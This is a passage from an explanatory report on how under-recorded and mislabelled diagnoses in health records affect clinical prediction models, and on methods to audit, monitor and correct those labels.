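Laboratory results also can't identify ill people whom nobody tested. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different testing habits, both coded 36 of every 100 ill patients, but hospital A had tested 90 of the 100 and hospital B only 45. Among ill patients with an abnormal result, A coded 40% and B coded 80%, so B would appear to code twice as well although both missed 64 patients. Developers should compare the share of patients tested at each site as well.

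### Reading a sample of charts

In a chart review, clinicians read the notes, results and letters of a sample of patients and decide who has the disease. They can find a diagnosis that a doctor described but never coded, and a code that a doctor entered only to justify a test.

Goldstein and colleagues reviewed codes for chronic hepatitis C at an urban US health centre. Of 3,773 adult patients, 77 had a code. The researchers read those patients' charts, invited some back for tests, and confirmed 47 infections, so the codes had a positive predictive value of 61%. Some of the other 30 patients may have cleared the virus, after which antibodies remain in the blood.

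Reviewing the charts of coded patients can't reveal how many infections the codes missed. The centre had since begun to offer every adult a test, and 5 of 341 patients who had a result but no code were infected. Goldstein and colleagues pooled these patients with the 77 coded ones and calculated a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%. In the pooled sample 18% of people had a code, compared with 2% at the health centre, so these figures don't describe the centre as a whole.

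If 5 in every 341 uncoded patients at the centre were infected, the centre had about 54 uncoded infections in addition to the 47 coded ones. The codes' sensitivity was then about 46% and their specificity about 99%. Because this estimate rests on only five cases, the sensitivity could plausibly be anything from 27% to 73%. Reviewers should sample coded and uncoded patients separately, as happened here, but then weight each group by its real size.

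The errors also seemed to differ by race. The positive predictive value was 38% for White patients and 66% for non-White patients. According to the codes, non-White patients were 1.73 times as likely as White patients to have hepatitis C, but the ratio fell to 1.03 (plausible range 0.59 to 1.86) after the researchers allowed for wrong codes. They had to enlarge their sample artificially for this calculation, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate of the difference.

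### Estimating prevalence from the recorded share

Once a hospital knows the sensitivity and specificity of its label, it can estimate how many patients are really ill. Rogan and Gladen described the calculation in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It takes the earlier equation for the share of people who carry the label and solves it for prevalence:

prevalence = (recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

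Hospital B, from the earlier comparison of two hospitals with identical patients, records the disease in 4.9% of its patients, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99%. The estimated true prevalence is (0.049 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.039 / 0.39, or 10%. A developer with these figures would therefore know not to lower the model's predictions to match the recorded rate.

The sensitivity and specificity have to be right for that hospital. If the developer used hospital A's sensitivity of 80% for hospital B, the estimate would be 4.9%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the disease was half as common at B as at A. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suggest that a lack of suitable figures may be the main reason researchers seldom use the method.

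Unsuitable values for sensitivity and specificity sometimes produce an impossible prevalence estimate, which is a useful warning. The pooled values from the hepatitis C study give an estimated prevalence of −7% at the health centre. A specificity of 92% would mean that about 8% of uninfected patients had a code, but only 2% of all patients had one. The formula also gives no estimate if ill and healthy people are equally likely to have the label, because the recorded share then contains no information about prevalence.

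When a disease is uncommon, a small error in specificity can greatly change the estimated prevalence. If specificity were 97% instead of 99%, the estimate for hospital B would be 5.1% instead of 10%. Edwards and colleagues give a real example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the validation study, which had estimated specificity from only 32 people without HIV.

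Suppose hospital B had 1,000 patients and estimated sensitivity from the charts of 100 ill people and specificity from the charts of 300 healthy people. The 95% confidence interval around its 10% estimate would run from about 5% to 15%. Even this interval may be too narrow. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly. Edwards and colleagues suggest resampling both the main data and the validation data instead.

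The result is a total, so it doesn't show which patients are ill. If error rates differ between groups, the hospital needs to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group, which requires a larger audit.

### Tracing a label to its source

A label can be wrong even when the codes behind it are right, because the program that turns codes into labels can contain errors. An auditor can check for this by rebuilding the labels from the original records and comparing them with the labels in the finished dataset.

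Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, examined a public dataset of 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV records. Each image had labels for eight diagnoses, including pneumonia, fracture and lung cancer. They retrieved the patients' 75,339 admissions and 1.13 million diagnosis codes, and found one rule that reproduced all eight labels for all but two patients. For each patient, the rule searched the codes from a single admission for certain words and copied the result to all of the patient's images, some of them taken years earlier or later.

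Only 36.0% of the images had labels from their own admission, while 31.9% had labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. Many of the labels from other admissions were still correct, because a patient often has the same diagnoses at both admissions, or none of the eight diagnoses at either. Applying the rule to each image's own admission changed at least one label for 36.8% of the images. The positive labels were less reliable than this figure suggests, because 13% to 56% of them, depending on the diagnosis, were negative for the admission in which the image was taken.

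The word search caused further errors. The "lung cancer" label included any code with the words "malignant neoplasm", and only 14.4% of the patients with that label had a cancer that began in the lung. Of the patients labeled with tuberculosis, 11.1% had a code for the disease itself. Most of the others had a reaction to a skin test or a past infection. The code that most often produced a fracture label was for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture.

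These errors greatly inflated the apparent accuracy of models. One set of models used only a few facts about the patient, such as age and blood counts. When the researchers divided the images at random into training and test sets, these models had an average AUROC of 0.960, because those facts could identify a patient whose other images were in the training set with the same copied label. When the researchers kept all of a patient's images in the same set, the AUROC was 0.592.

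Better labels could also raise the AUROC. An image model's AUROC for lung cancer was 0.650 when the labels came from the right admission but still relied on the original word search, and 0.818 when the label required a cancer that began in the lung. The second label defines a different and perhaps easier task, so removing errors doesn't explain the whole gain.

Bui and colleagues could trace the labels back only to the codes. They did not have clinicians check their improved labels, so some patients with a pneumonia code may not have had pneumonia.

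### Tests for changed inputs

Once a model is in use, a hospital usually has the model's inputs within hours, long before it knows who became ill. It can compare recent inputs with the training data using a two-sample test, which estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if nothing had changed.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the main ways to test whether a model's inputs have changed. One is to test each input separately. With 100 inputs, about five would appear to have changed by chance at the usual 5% level, so each has to meet a stricter level of 0.05%. Another is to condense the inputs into a few numbers and test those. Using an already trained model's predictions as those numbers worked best in the paper's experiments, but these used handwritten digits and small photographs, not health records.

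A developer can also train a second model, called a domain classifier, to predict whether a patient came from the old data or the new. The classifier is trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. If the two datasets are the same size and the classifier is correct clearly more than half the time, the data have changed. The patients it most confidently assigns to the new data show what the change looks like. Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining reliable labels for those patients and checking the original model on them, because many changes are harmless.

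The classifier may detect only a new item number for heart rate, which matters a lot if the model uses the old number but not if it doesn't use heart rate. A change in the mix of patients can also matter. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports that a model found between 50% and 79% of cases of diabetic eye disease that needed referral, depending on the patient's ethnic group. If all of a clinic's cases came from the group with the 79% rate, and later half came from the group with the 50% rate, the model would find about 65% of cases instead of 79%.

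#### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tried such tests on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system near Toronto (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). During the first wave of Covid-19, the model's average AUROC for 14 findings barely changed, but a test that combined image features with the model's predictions detected a change in the data after a delay.

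Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance. Their result could also mean that the test flagged a change that didn't harm the model. But an average over 14 findings can hide a problem with one of them, and in their simulations the scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did.

The tests needed a lot of images. With 500 in each sample, the researchers could not detect even large increases in the proportion of men. With 4,000, they detected a 40% increase, but a small hospital might need months to collect that many X-rays. The tests were also more sensitive to some changes than others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A 5% increase in patients aged 18–35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65.

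#### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their monitor compared the model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones, so it didn't require data on who had died.

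The monitor detected differences between academic and community hospitals, and changes at one hospital in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (a sign of heart strain) and D-dimer (a sign of clotting). After these changes, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, it fell by 0.26 after the BNP change. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage. For the pandemic, it found no shift when the researchers compared whole periods, but it found one in April 2020 when they used a moving two-week window.

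These results suggest that changes in doctors' testing habits can harm a model and that a hospital can detect some of these changes without outcome labels. Some of the subgroups were small, so the exact losses are uncertain. The paper also reports that, during the pandemic, retraining the model after each alarm raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. That gain is implausibly large. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the old model would have had to score 0.56 or less, but it generally scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the study's main patient groups.

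The outcome was death, which hospitals record reliably, so the study didn't test whether the monitor could detect a change in how staff record a diagnosis. In general, the monitor could not detect such a change. For example, if staff stop coding half of the heart failure they find, a model that doesn't use heart failure codes as an input will have the same inputs and make the same predictions as before.

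### Black-box shift estimation

A hospital can also use the model's predictions to estimate how common the outcome has become. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this black-box shift estimation because it works with any model, even an inaccurate one, as long as its predictions differ between cases and non-cases. For a yes-or-no outcome,

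estimated share of cases = (share flagged now − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

The two rates come from the original labelled data. If the model flagged 70% of recorded cases and 10% of non-cases in those data, and now flags 16% of all patients, the estimated share of recorded cases is now (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 10%. The algebra is the same as in the Rogan–Gladen estimate, with the model's flag in place of the recorded diagnosis.

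For several possible diagnoses, the calculation becomes w = C⁻¹μ. The table C gives the share of the original patients with each combination of predicted and recorded diagnosis, and μ lists how often the model now predicts each diagnosis. Each entry in w is the current frequency of a diagnosis divided by its original frequency.

The method assumes label shift, which means that a disease may become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs must stay the same among patients with the disease and among those without it. Lipton and colleagues consider this reasonable for many diseases, because diseases cause symptoms. The assumption fails if a new strain causes different symptoms or if staff start to record the inputs differently. The method also requires every diagnosis at the new site to have been present in the original data.

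The estimate is most useful for finding label drift if the hospital compares it with the share of its patients who have a recorded diagnosis. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at both hospital A and hospital B, and a model flags 60% of ill patients and 8% of healthy ones. It then flags 13.2% of patients at each hospital. Using A's labels, the method estimates that 8.9% of B's patients should have a recorded diagnosis, but only 4.9% do. The gap suggests that B's staff record a smaller share of cases than A's staff do.

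If the disease really were rarer at B, affecting 4.9% of patients, the model would flag only about 10.5% and the estimate would drop to about 3%. The estimate would be too low because false positives make up more of the recorded cases when a disease is rarer, so recorded cases would look different at the two hospitals. The method can therefore suggest which explanation is more likely, but charts are needed to confirm it. The method would also miss the problem if B coded fewer of the model's inputs as well, because the model would then flag fewer patients, just as it would if fewer were ill.

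### Calibration tracking and control charts

When outcomes become available, the hospital can compare the number of cases the model predicted each month with the number that staff recorded. A control chart plots these results over time and marks how far they should vary by chance, usually three standard deviations either way.

Suppose hospital A treats 1,000 patients a month and the model predicts 89 recorded cases. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.089 × 0.911), or 9, so the limits are 62 and 116. If recording sensitivity fell suddenly from 80% to 40%, staff would record about 49 cases, and the chart would probably raise an alarm in the first month. If sensitivity fell only to 70%, they would record about 79 cases, and the count would drop below 62 about once every four years. A cumulative chart, which adds up the monthly shortfalls, would usually detect this smaller change within about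 ten months.

An alarm doesn't show whether staff are coding fewer cases, the disease has become less common, or doctors have used the model's alerts to prevent it. Calibration charts are still better than AUROC charts for detecting these changes, because AUROC barely changes when recording falls uniformly.

The outcomes can also come too late. If a model predicts in January which patients will develop heart failure within a year, the hospital can't fully check those predictions until the following January, and coding adds a further delay. *TRIAGE* recommends that hospitals meanwhile monitor the inputs and the spread of predicted risks, and periodically retest the model on data from new patients. It also advises running these checks separately for different groups of patients, because the model's average performance can stay stable while its performance in one group declines.

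### Dividing a performance loss among its causes

Once outcomes show that a model is doing worse, a hospital will want to know why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the drop in performance into a part due to a change in the mix of patients and a part due to a change in outcomes among similar patients. It estimates how the model would perform if only one of these had changed.

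When two changes together lower a model's accuracy, the share of the drop attributed to each can depend on which is counted first. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by using Shapley values, which average each change's effect over every possible order. Suppose accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, and that the change in patients alone would have lowered it by 4 points and the change in outcomes alone by 8. The change in patients accounts for 4 points if it is counted first and 2 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 3 points. The change in outcomes accounts for 8 or 6, so its share is 7.

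*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) goes further and looks for the individual variables responsible for a drop in performance. It tested a hospital readmission model, developed on a general patient population, on patients with heart failure. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because the patients were different. The two diagnoses that contributed most were conditions caused by drugs or poisons, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. The second may partly reflect coding habits, since a doctor can easily leave out a disorder that no longer needs treatment.

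These methods group label drift with real changes in the disease, as loss due to different outcomes. Hospitals A and B have identical patients, so the methods would attribute the whole drop in measured AUROC, from 0.76 to 0.73, to different outcomes. A developer might then look for a biological or medical explanation, when the drop actually occurs because B's staff code fewer cases.

### Predicting performance at a hospital without labels

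Before launch, a developer often has inputs from the new hospital but no outcomes, and labels from the old hospital only for patients whom doctors tested. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, published an estimator in June 2026 that deals with both problems at once. It estimates how large the model's errors will be at the new hospital, using weights for the tested patients at the old one:

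weight = (how common such patients are at the new hospital ÷ how common they are at the old one) ÷ the chance that the old hospital tested them.

If people over 80 make up 20% of patients at the new hospital and 10% at the old one, and the old hospital tested 25% of its patients over 80, each of those tested patients gets a weight of (20% ÷ 10%) ÷ 25% = 8. Large weights make the result unstable, so the estimator first predicts the model's error for each patient at the new hospital, then uses the weighted patients only to correct those predictions.

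Ulichney and Coston tested the new estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions across the US. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its errors at three others with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. They simulated the outcomes and the testing so that they would know the model's true errors, and made older patients more likely to be ill and less likely to be tested. The new estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, but not always the lowest total error. At one hospital, a method that corrected only for differences between the hospitals' patients had about the same total error, and at another, so did a method that corrected only for selective testing. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

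The researchers also tried the new estimator on real outcomes, such as a high BNP result or low blood oxygen, which are known only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For BNP at two of the hospitals and low oxygen at one, the estimator predicted clearly larger errors than the uncorrected figure from the first hospital. The researchers couldn't check which figure was more accurate, because the untested patients' results are unknown.

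The estimator assumes that doctors choose whom to test using only facts in the dataset, and that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals. When the researchers broke either assumption in simulations, every method they tried became increasingly biased. Label drift breaks the second assumption if the outcome is a diagnosis code. If a model moved from hospital A to hospital B, and the two had identical patients but recorded diagnoses differently, the estimator would predict no change in the model's performance against the record, even though that performance would fall.

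### What each check can miss

| What changes | Test of inputs | Predicted and recorded cases | Chart review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff code half as many cases of the predicted disease | No change | Model seems to overpredict | Sensitivity has fallen |
| The disease becomes half as common | Often a change | Model overpredicts | Sensitivity is unchanged |
| Staff code fewer risk factors and fewer outcomes | A change | May still match | Sensitivity has fallen |
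| Doctors stop testing patients with low predicted risks | Often no change at first | Model may seem to find more of the cases | Misses the untested cases |

In the last row, every routine check can fail. The missed patients have no code, and their notes probably contain nothing that would make a reviewer suspect the disease. To find them, the hospital would have to test a random sample of patients with low model scores.

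Performance monitors have a related weakness. They treat the record as the truth, so a model that has learned to predict who visits the doctor often can look accurate for years. Kore and colleagues warn that labels extracted by software from medical text can also drift, so a monitor that uses them may become less reliable when the hospital needs it.

Repeating the chart review every year would distinguish a change in coding from a change in disease. With 50 ill patients in each year's sample, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 40% would be obvious, but a fall to 70% could easily be due to chance. If 10% of patients are ill, reviewers would need to read about 500 randomly chosen charts to find 50 ill patients. They could read fewer by sampling likely cases more heavily and weighting the results.

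### Monitoring requirements

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. These systems include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Hospitals that use them must monitor them according to the developer's instructions and report risks. Under the act, training and testing data should also be as free of errors as possible, and developers must document where the data came from and how they labelled it.

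In the US, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device. A developer can then retrain a model within the limits of the plan without a new application each time. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended in voluntary guidance that hospitals monitor the quality of their AI tools after launch.

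A hospital could follow a monitoring plan faithfully and still miss label drift if the plan measures performance only against recorded diagnoses.

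## Correcting labels and updating models

When a developer finds that recorded labels are wrong, the remedies available depend on what else is known about the patients. Some remedies are meant to make the model predict the disease itself, while others only make its predictions match locally recorded diagnoses more closely.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What the model then predicts |
|---|---|---|
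| Relabelling | Test results or chart reviews for many patients | The disease, as the test or the reviewers define it |
| Correction for known error rates | An audit of a sample of patients | The disease, if the audited rates apply to everyone |
| Learning from positive and unlabelled patients | Assumptions about which ill patients get a diagnosis on record | The disease, if the assumptions hold |
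| Recalibration or retraining | Recent local records | The local record |
| A shared outcome definition | Comparable data at every site | A record built by the same rule everywhere |
| Training that anticipates drift | Models from earlier years and some recent records | The record, now and in later years |

### Replacing the labels

The most direct remedy is to ignore the recorded diagnosis and label patients by laboratory criteria or a chart review. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model that predicts gestational diabetes, diabetes that begins in pregnancy, improves with more accurate labels. At the Dublin maternity hospital in the study, staff record the condition by choosing from a drop-down list. The diabetes team keeps a separate list and adds women to it once a laboratory glucose test has confirmed the diagnosis.

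The team's list contained 3,952 cases among 37,651 pregnancies between 2018 and 2022. The health record showed 3,388 of them, a sensitivity of 86%, and another 771 cases that were not on the team's list. Because the missed and extra cases nearly cancelled out, the prevalence was 11.0% in the record and 10.5% on the team's list.

The researchers trained logistic regression models on 79 facts known by about the 12th week of pregnancy. They left out data from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing. They reported the AUROC and the average precision, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all alert thresholds.

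| Training labels | Test labels | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health record | Validated | 0.817 | 0.451 |
| Validated | Validated | 0.817 | 0.450 |
| Validated | Health record | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Correcting the training labels made no difference to the model's performance, but testing the same model against the uncorrected record made it look less precise. Germaine and colleagues think the training errors did little harm because only 3.5% of the labels were wrong. When they added more errors artificially, performance gradually fell. In UK Biobank, where the missing diagnoses followed a pattern, Jeong and colleagues found that training on blood results did help.

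The Dublin researchers also dropped pregnancies from the validated data when the two sources disagreed, instead of relabelling them. The comparison therefore can't show how well either model identifies women whose diabetes the record missed. The team's list also can't include anyone who never had the glucose test.

The record's errors don't seem to have been random either. If they had been unrelated to the model's scores, the AUROC against the record would have been about 0.76, according to the formula used earlier for hospitals A and B, but the researchers measured 0.814. The women with a diagnosis only in the health record probably had fairly high scores, and some of them may really have had diabetes.

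### Using error rates from an audit

A hospital that has audited a sample of charts knows roughly how often its labels are wrong, but not which ones. It can still correct a model's predictions by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to each patient's predicted risk instead of the recorded total. For a patient with a true risk of 40%, models trained on the records of hospitals A and B predict 32.6% and 16.6%, respectively, and the formula corrects both to 40%.

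Correcting predicted risks with audited rates works only if those rates apply to patients like the one being assessed. If records include 60% of cases among frequent visitors and 20% among people who rarely visit, using an average of 40% for everyone will make the corrected risks too high for the first group and too low for the second.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled patients

Without an audit, a developer can treat recorded patients as ill and everyone else as unknown instead of healthy. Computer scientists call this positive–unlabelled learning. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, set out its best-known form:

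P(D=1 given x) = P(Y=1 given x) / c.

Here c is the recording sensitivity. If the record contains half of all cases, a patient with a 6% chance of a recorded diagnosis has a 12% chance of being ill.

The formula assumes that every recorded case is a true one. In Dublin, this assumption would have made the estimate worse, because dividing the recorded prevalence of 11.0% by the sensitivity of 86% gives 12.9%, which is further from the team's figure of 10.5% than the uncorrected prevalence is.

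It also requires c to be the same for every ill person, an assumption that the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls "selected completely at random". Under this assumption, the correction can improve calibration but not ranking, because dividing every prediction by the same number leaves patients in the same order. A clinic that tests the 10% of people with the highest scores would test the same people with or without the correction.

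The developer also has to find c, which is the recorded share of patients divided by the true prevalence. Either c or the true prevalence could be calculated from the other, but the record contains neither. A disease with few recorded cases may be rare or poorly recorded. The developer could estimate c by assuming that some combination of findings makes the disease certain. The share of patients with those findings who have a recorded diagnosis would then equal c. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, consider this assumption unrealistic in medicine, where symptoms seldom make a diagnosis certain.

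#### When the chance of a record varies

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, let the chance of being recorded depend on the patient, so c becomes c(x). They give health records as an example, since not everyone who is ill sees a doctor. But c(x) is even harder to find than c, as an invented example shows:

| | Frequent visitors | Rare visitors |
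|---|---|---|
| Recorded risk | 6% | 2% |
| True risk if the record catches 50% of cases in both groups | 12% | 4% |
| True risk if it catches 75% and 25% | 8% | 8% |

Both explanations fit the records perfectly, so adding more patients would not help a developer choose between them. The choice would be easier with independent measurements, such as the blood results that Jeong and colleagues used for their correction.

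Bekker and colleagues reduce the possibilities by assuming that recording depends on fewer facts than the disease does. For example, a patient's blood pressure might affect the risk of a disease but not the chance that a doctor records the disease. Their algorithm then estimates the risk of disease and the chance of recording together. If c(x) is 25% for some patients, each recorded case represents four ill people, three of them unrecorded, and the training data can be weighted to match. The assumption is doubtful for diagnoses because doctors use risk factors to decide whom to test. Even if it holds, the method needs more information, such as a group of patients who are certainly ill, to set the overall level of risk.

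Shanmugam and Pierson's method estimates how much more common a disease truly is in one group than in another, but not how common it is in either. They assume that recorded cases are real, that c is constant within each group, and that people with the same symptoms have the same risk in both groups. If people in one group are diagnosed twice as often as people with the same symptoms in the other, the method attributes the difference to recording and corrects for it.

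If people with the same symptoms have a higher risk of disease in one group, the method will wrongly attribute that group's extra disease to better recording. Shanmugam and Pierson show that when this group also has the higher prevalence, the method underestimates the difference in prevalence between groups, so its estimate is still useful as a minimum. They suggest checking whether a model without the method's assumptions predicts recorded diagnoses better. If it does, at least one assumption is probably wrong, but a similar fit does not prove the assumptions right.

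### Adding knowledge about testing and disease

Developers can narrow the possibilities further if they know something about how doctors choose whom to test, how common the disease is, or how it progresses.

#### Provisional labels for untested patients

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, deal with datasets that count untested patients as healthy. Their algorithm first trains one model on tested patients to predict disease, and another on everyone to predict who gets a test. It then alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximization:

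1. Tested patients keep their results, and each untested patient gets the disease model's current prediction as a provisional label, such as 0.3.
2. The algorithm retrains the disease model on these labels. It also pushes the predicted risk, multiplied by the chance of a test, towards the label in the original dataset.

The second step lowers predictions for untested patients, especially those who resemble people doctors usually test. This is meant to stop the model from overestimating the risk of heavily tested groups relative to others. Chang and Wiens assume that testing depends only on facts in the data. They also assume that group membership, such as ethnicity, affects testing but does not affect the disease once the other facts are known.

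The researchers tested the algorithm on 5,301 patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston hospital database. About 90% of these patients had had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the sepsis labels as true, then hid some of them using invented rules about who was tested. In the main comparison, the algorithm's median AUROC was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on every label. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller performance gap between Black and White patients than the algorithm did.

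Results on entirely simulated data were more mixed. With a quarter of patients tested, the algorithm's median AUROC was 0.787, higher than the 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy but lower than the 0.815 for one trained only on tested patients. The algorithm was more dependable than the model trained only on tested patients, with a worst AUROC across the simulated diseases of 0.768 compared with 0.623.

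The algorithm is meant to predict the disease itself, but the study can't show whether it corrects for real doctors' decisions about whom to test, because the researchers made up the testing rules. The algorithm also can't learn to predict the disease in kinds of patients who are never tested.

#### A known prevalence

Doctors also act on things the record leaves out, such as how ill someone looks. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) allows for this by splitting each person's risk into a part that depends on recorded data and a part that depends on unrecorded factors. In its model, the chance of being tested rises with total risk and can also depend on other things, such as screening policy.

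A model this flexible could fit the data in many ways, so it needs two constraints. The average risk must match the known prevalence of the disease, and some patient characteristics can affect testing only by changing the risk of disease. For example, a woman's height might slightly change her risk of cancer but shouldn't otherwise affect whether she gets tested.

They applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 women in UK Biobank aged 45 or under. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women received a cancer diagnosis. The researchers set the overall risk at 2%, which implies a risk of about 1% among women without a mammogram. When they removed this constraint, the model estimated that risk rises with age and then falls, contrary to what is known about breast cancer. Women who have a mammogram unusually young tend to be at high risk, and the model had generalized from them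 to all women their age.

Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. For untested women, the researchers had to rely on those who came to a later follow-up visit, among whom the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. This is encouraging, but it covers only some untested women and only cancers diagnosed after the ten-year period.

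The method is meant to estimate disease rather than diagnoses, but its estimates depend on the prevalence figure. The 2% came from national statistics on diagnosed breast cancer, which also miss undiagnosed cases. For a disease such as chronic kidney disease, where a large share of cases go undiagnosed, a figure based on diagnoses would carry the under-recording into the correction.

#### The stage at diagnosis

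If doctors usually find one group's kidney disease at an advanced stage, they have probably missed many early cases in that group. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) use this clue in a hidden Markov model in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*. The model assumes that patients move from no disease to early and then late disease, and that their stage is hidden except when a test occasionally reveals it.

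For each six-month period, the model estimates the chance that the disease advances and the chance that a doctor tests for it. The chance of a test may vary between groups while people are healthy or in the early stage, but must be the same for everyone in the late stage. The researchers then estimate who would have received a diagnosis if doctors had tested everyone as often as a reference group. They add these cases to the labels and train an ordinary prediction model.

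The study used data on 123,460 UK Biobank participants, 3,524 of whom were diagnosed with chronic kidney disease within five years. In any six months, people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test for the disease compared with people without diabetes, and women had lower odds than men. With the estimated extra cases included, there were 1.55 times as many cases as a standard model predicted and 1.01 times as many as the corrected model predicted.

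That 1.01 is weak evidence that the correction works, because the extra cases used to test it came from the same hidden Markov model. Simulations with known outcomes are more informative. In these, the ratio in the underdiagnosed group improved from 1.34 to 1.01 when all the assumptions held, but only from 1.33 to 1.20 when the tests missed some disease.

One of the hidden Markov model's estimates also conflicts with other evidence. The model treats stages 3 to 5 as late disease and estimates a 58% chance of a test, and therefore a diagnosis, every six months. At that rate, nearly everyone in those stages would have a diagnosis within three years. In the same cohort, Jeong and colleagues found that only 55% of people with unrecorded reduced kidney function had a recorded diagnosis after five years. The model did not use eGFR results, so it probably underestimates how much of this disease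 goes unrecorded.

The corrected model predicts the diagnoses doctors would make at the reference group's testing rate, not the disease itself. The paper's text describes this group as people with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, but its formula describes people with none of these conditions. Because diabetes has a large effect on testing, a developer would need to resolve this discrepancy before using the method.

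### Updating a model for a new site or year

Hospitals usually correct an existing model with simpler methods such as recalibration, which needs data from few patients. But recalibration adjusts predicted risks to match the diagnosis rate in the local record, which made it harmful at hospital B. A hospital that has done an audit can avoid this by recalibrating to the corrected prevalence, which at hospital B is 10% rather than the recorded 4.9%.

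Many hospitals may not know how well calibrated their model was to begin with. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals or clinics had put into use. Developers had checked calibration for only 32% of them during development, and only 27% had been tested on outside data.

Updating can also target the inputs that have changed. Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, used data on 1,847 patients to adapt a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They changed the definition of one input, re-estimated the weight of another and added a third. These changes can repair signal drift, but they don't correct any errors in the outcome label.

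Full retraining re-estimates the whole model from recent data. The model can then adapt to new treatments and codes, but it also learns the hospital's current recording habits. Retraining on the latest year alone may leave too few cases of a rare outcome, but pooling all years mixes current patterns with outdated ones.

A shared outcome definition prevents one source of label drift because every site turns its records into labels by the same rule. This makes results easier to compare, but it can't make staff at different sites record the same things. Guo and colleagues applied the same definitions at SickKids and Stanford and still found very different coding rates. A shared definition identifies the disease itself only if it uses evidence that every site collects in the same way from similar patients.

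#### Preparing for future drift

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* describes a method, ADAPT, that prepares a model for later changes so that hospitals need to retrain it less often. It first fits a separate model to each past year and to the current one. It then treats weighted mixtures of these models as possible futures and keeps those that predict reasonably well on a held-out set of current patients. It chooses the model whose worst performance across these possible futures is best. From earlier years, a hospital needs only the models' coefficients, not the patient records.

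The researchers tested ADAPT on patients with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham. The models predicted whether a patient's record would show a suicide attempt in the year after a randomly chosen visit. The researchers also applied these models to patients at Duke, using the same codes to define attempts at both health systems.

| Average AUROC | Trained on latest year only | Trained on all years to date | ADAPT |
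|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham, same year | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| Duke, same year | 0.799 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| Mass General Brigham in 2020, older models | 0.829 | 0.846 | 0.881 |
| Duke in 2020, older models | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.800 |

ADAPT performed best in every comparison, and its performance declined more slowly than that of models retrained in the ordinary way. When the researchers tested eight-year-old models at Mass General Brigham, ADAPT had lost 7.7% of its AUROC above 0.5 on average, compared with 12.1% for models trained on all years to date and more than 17% for those trained on a single year.

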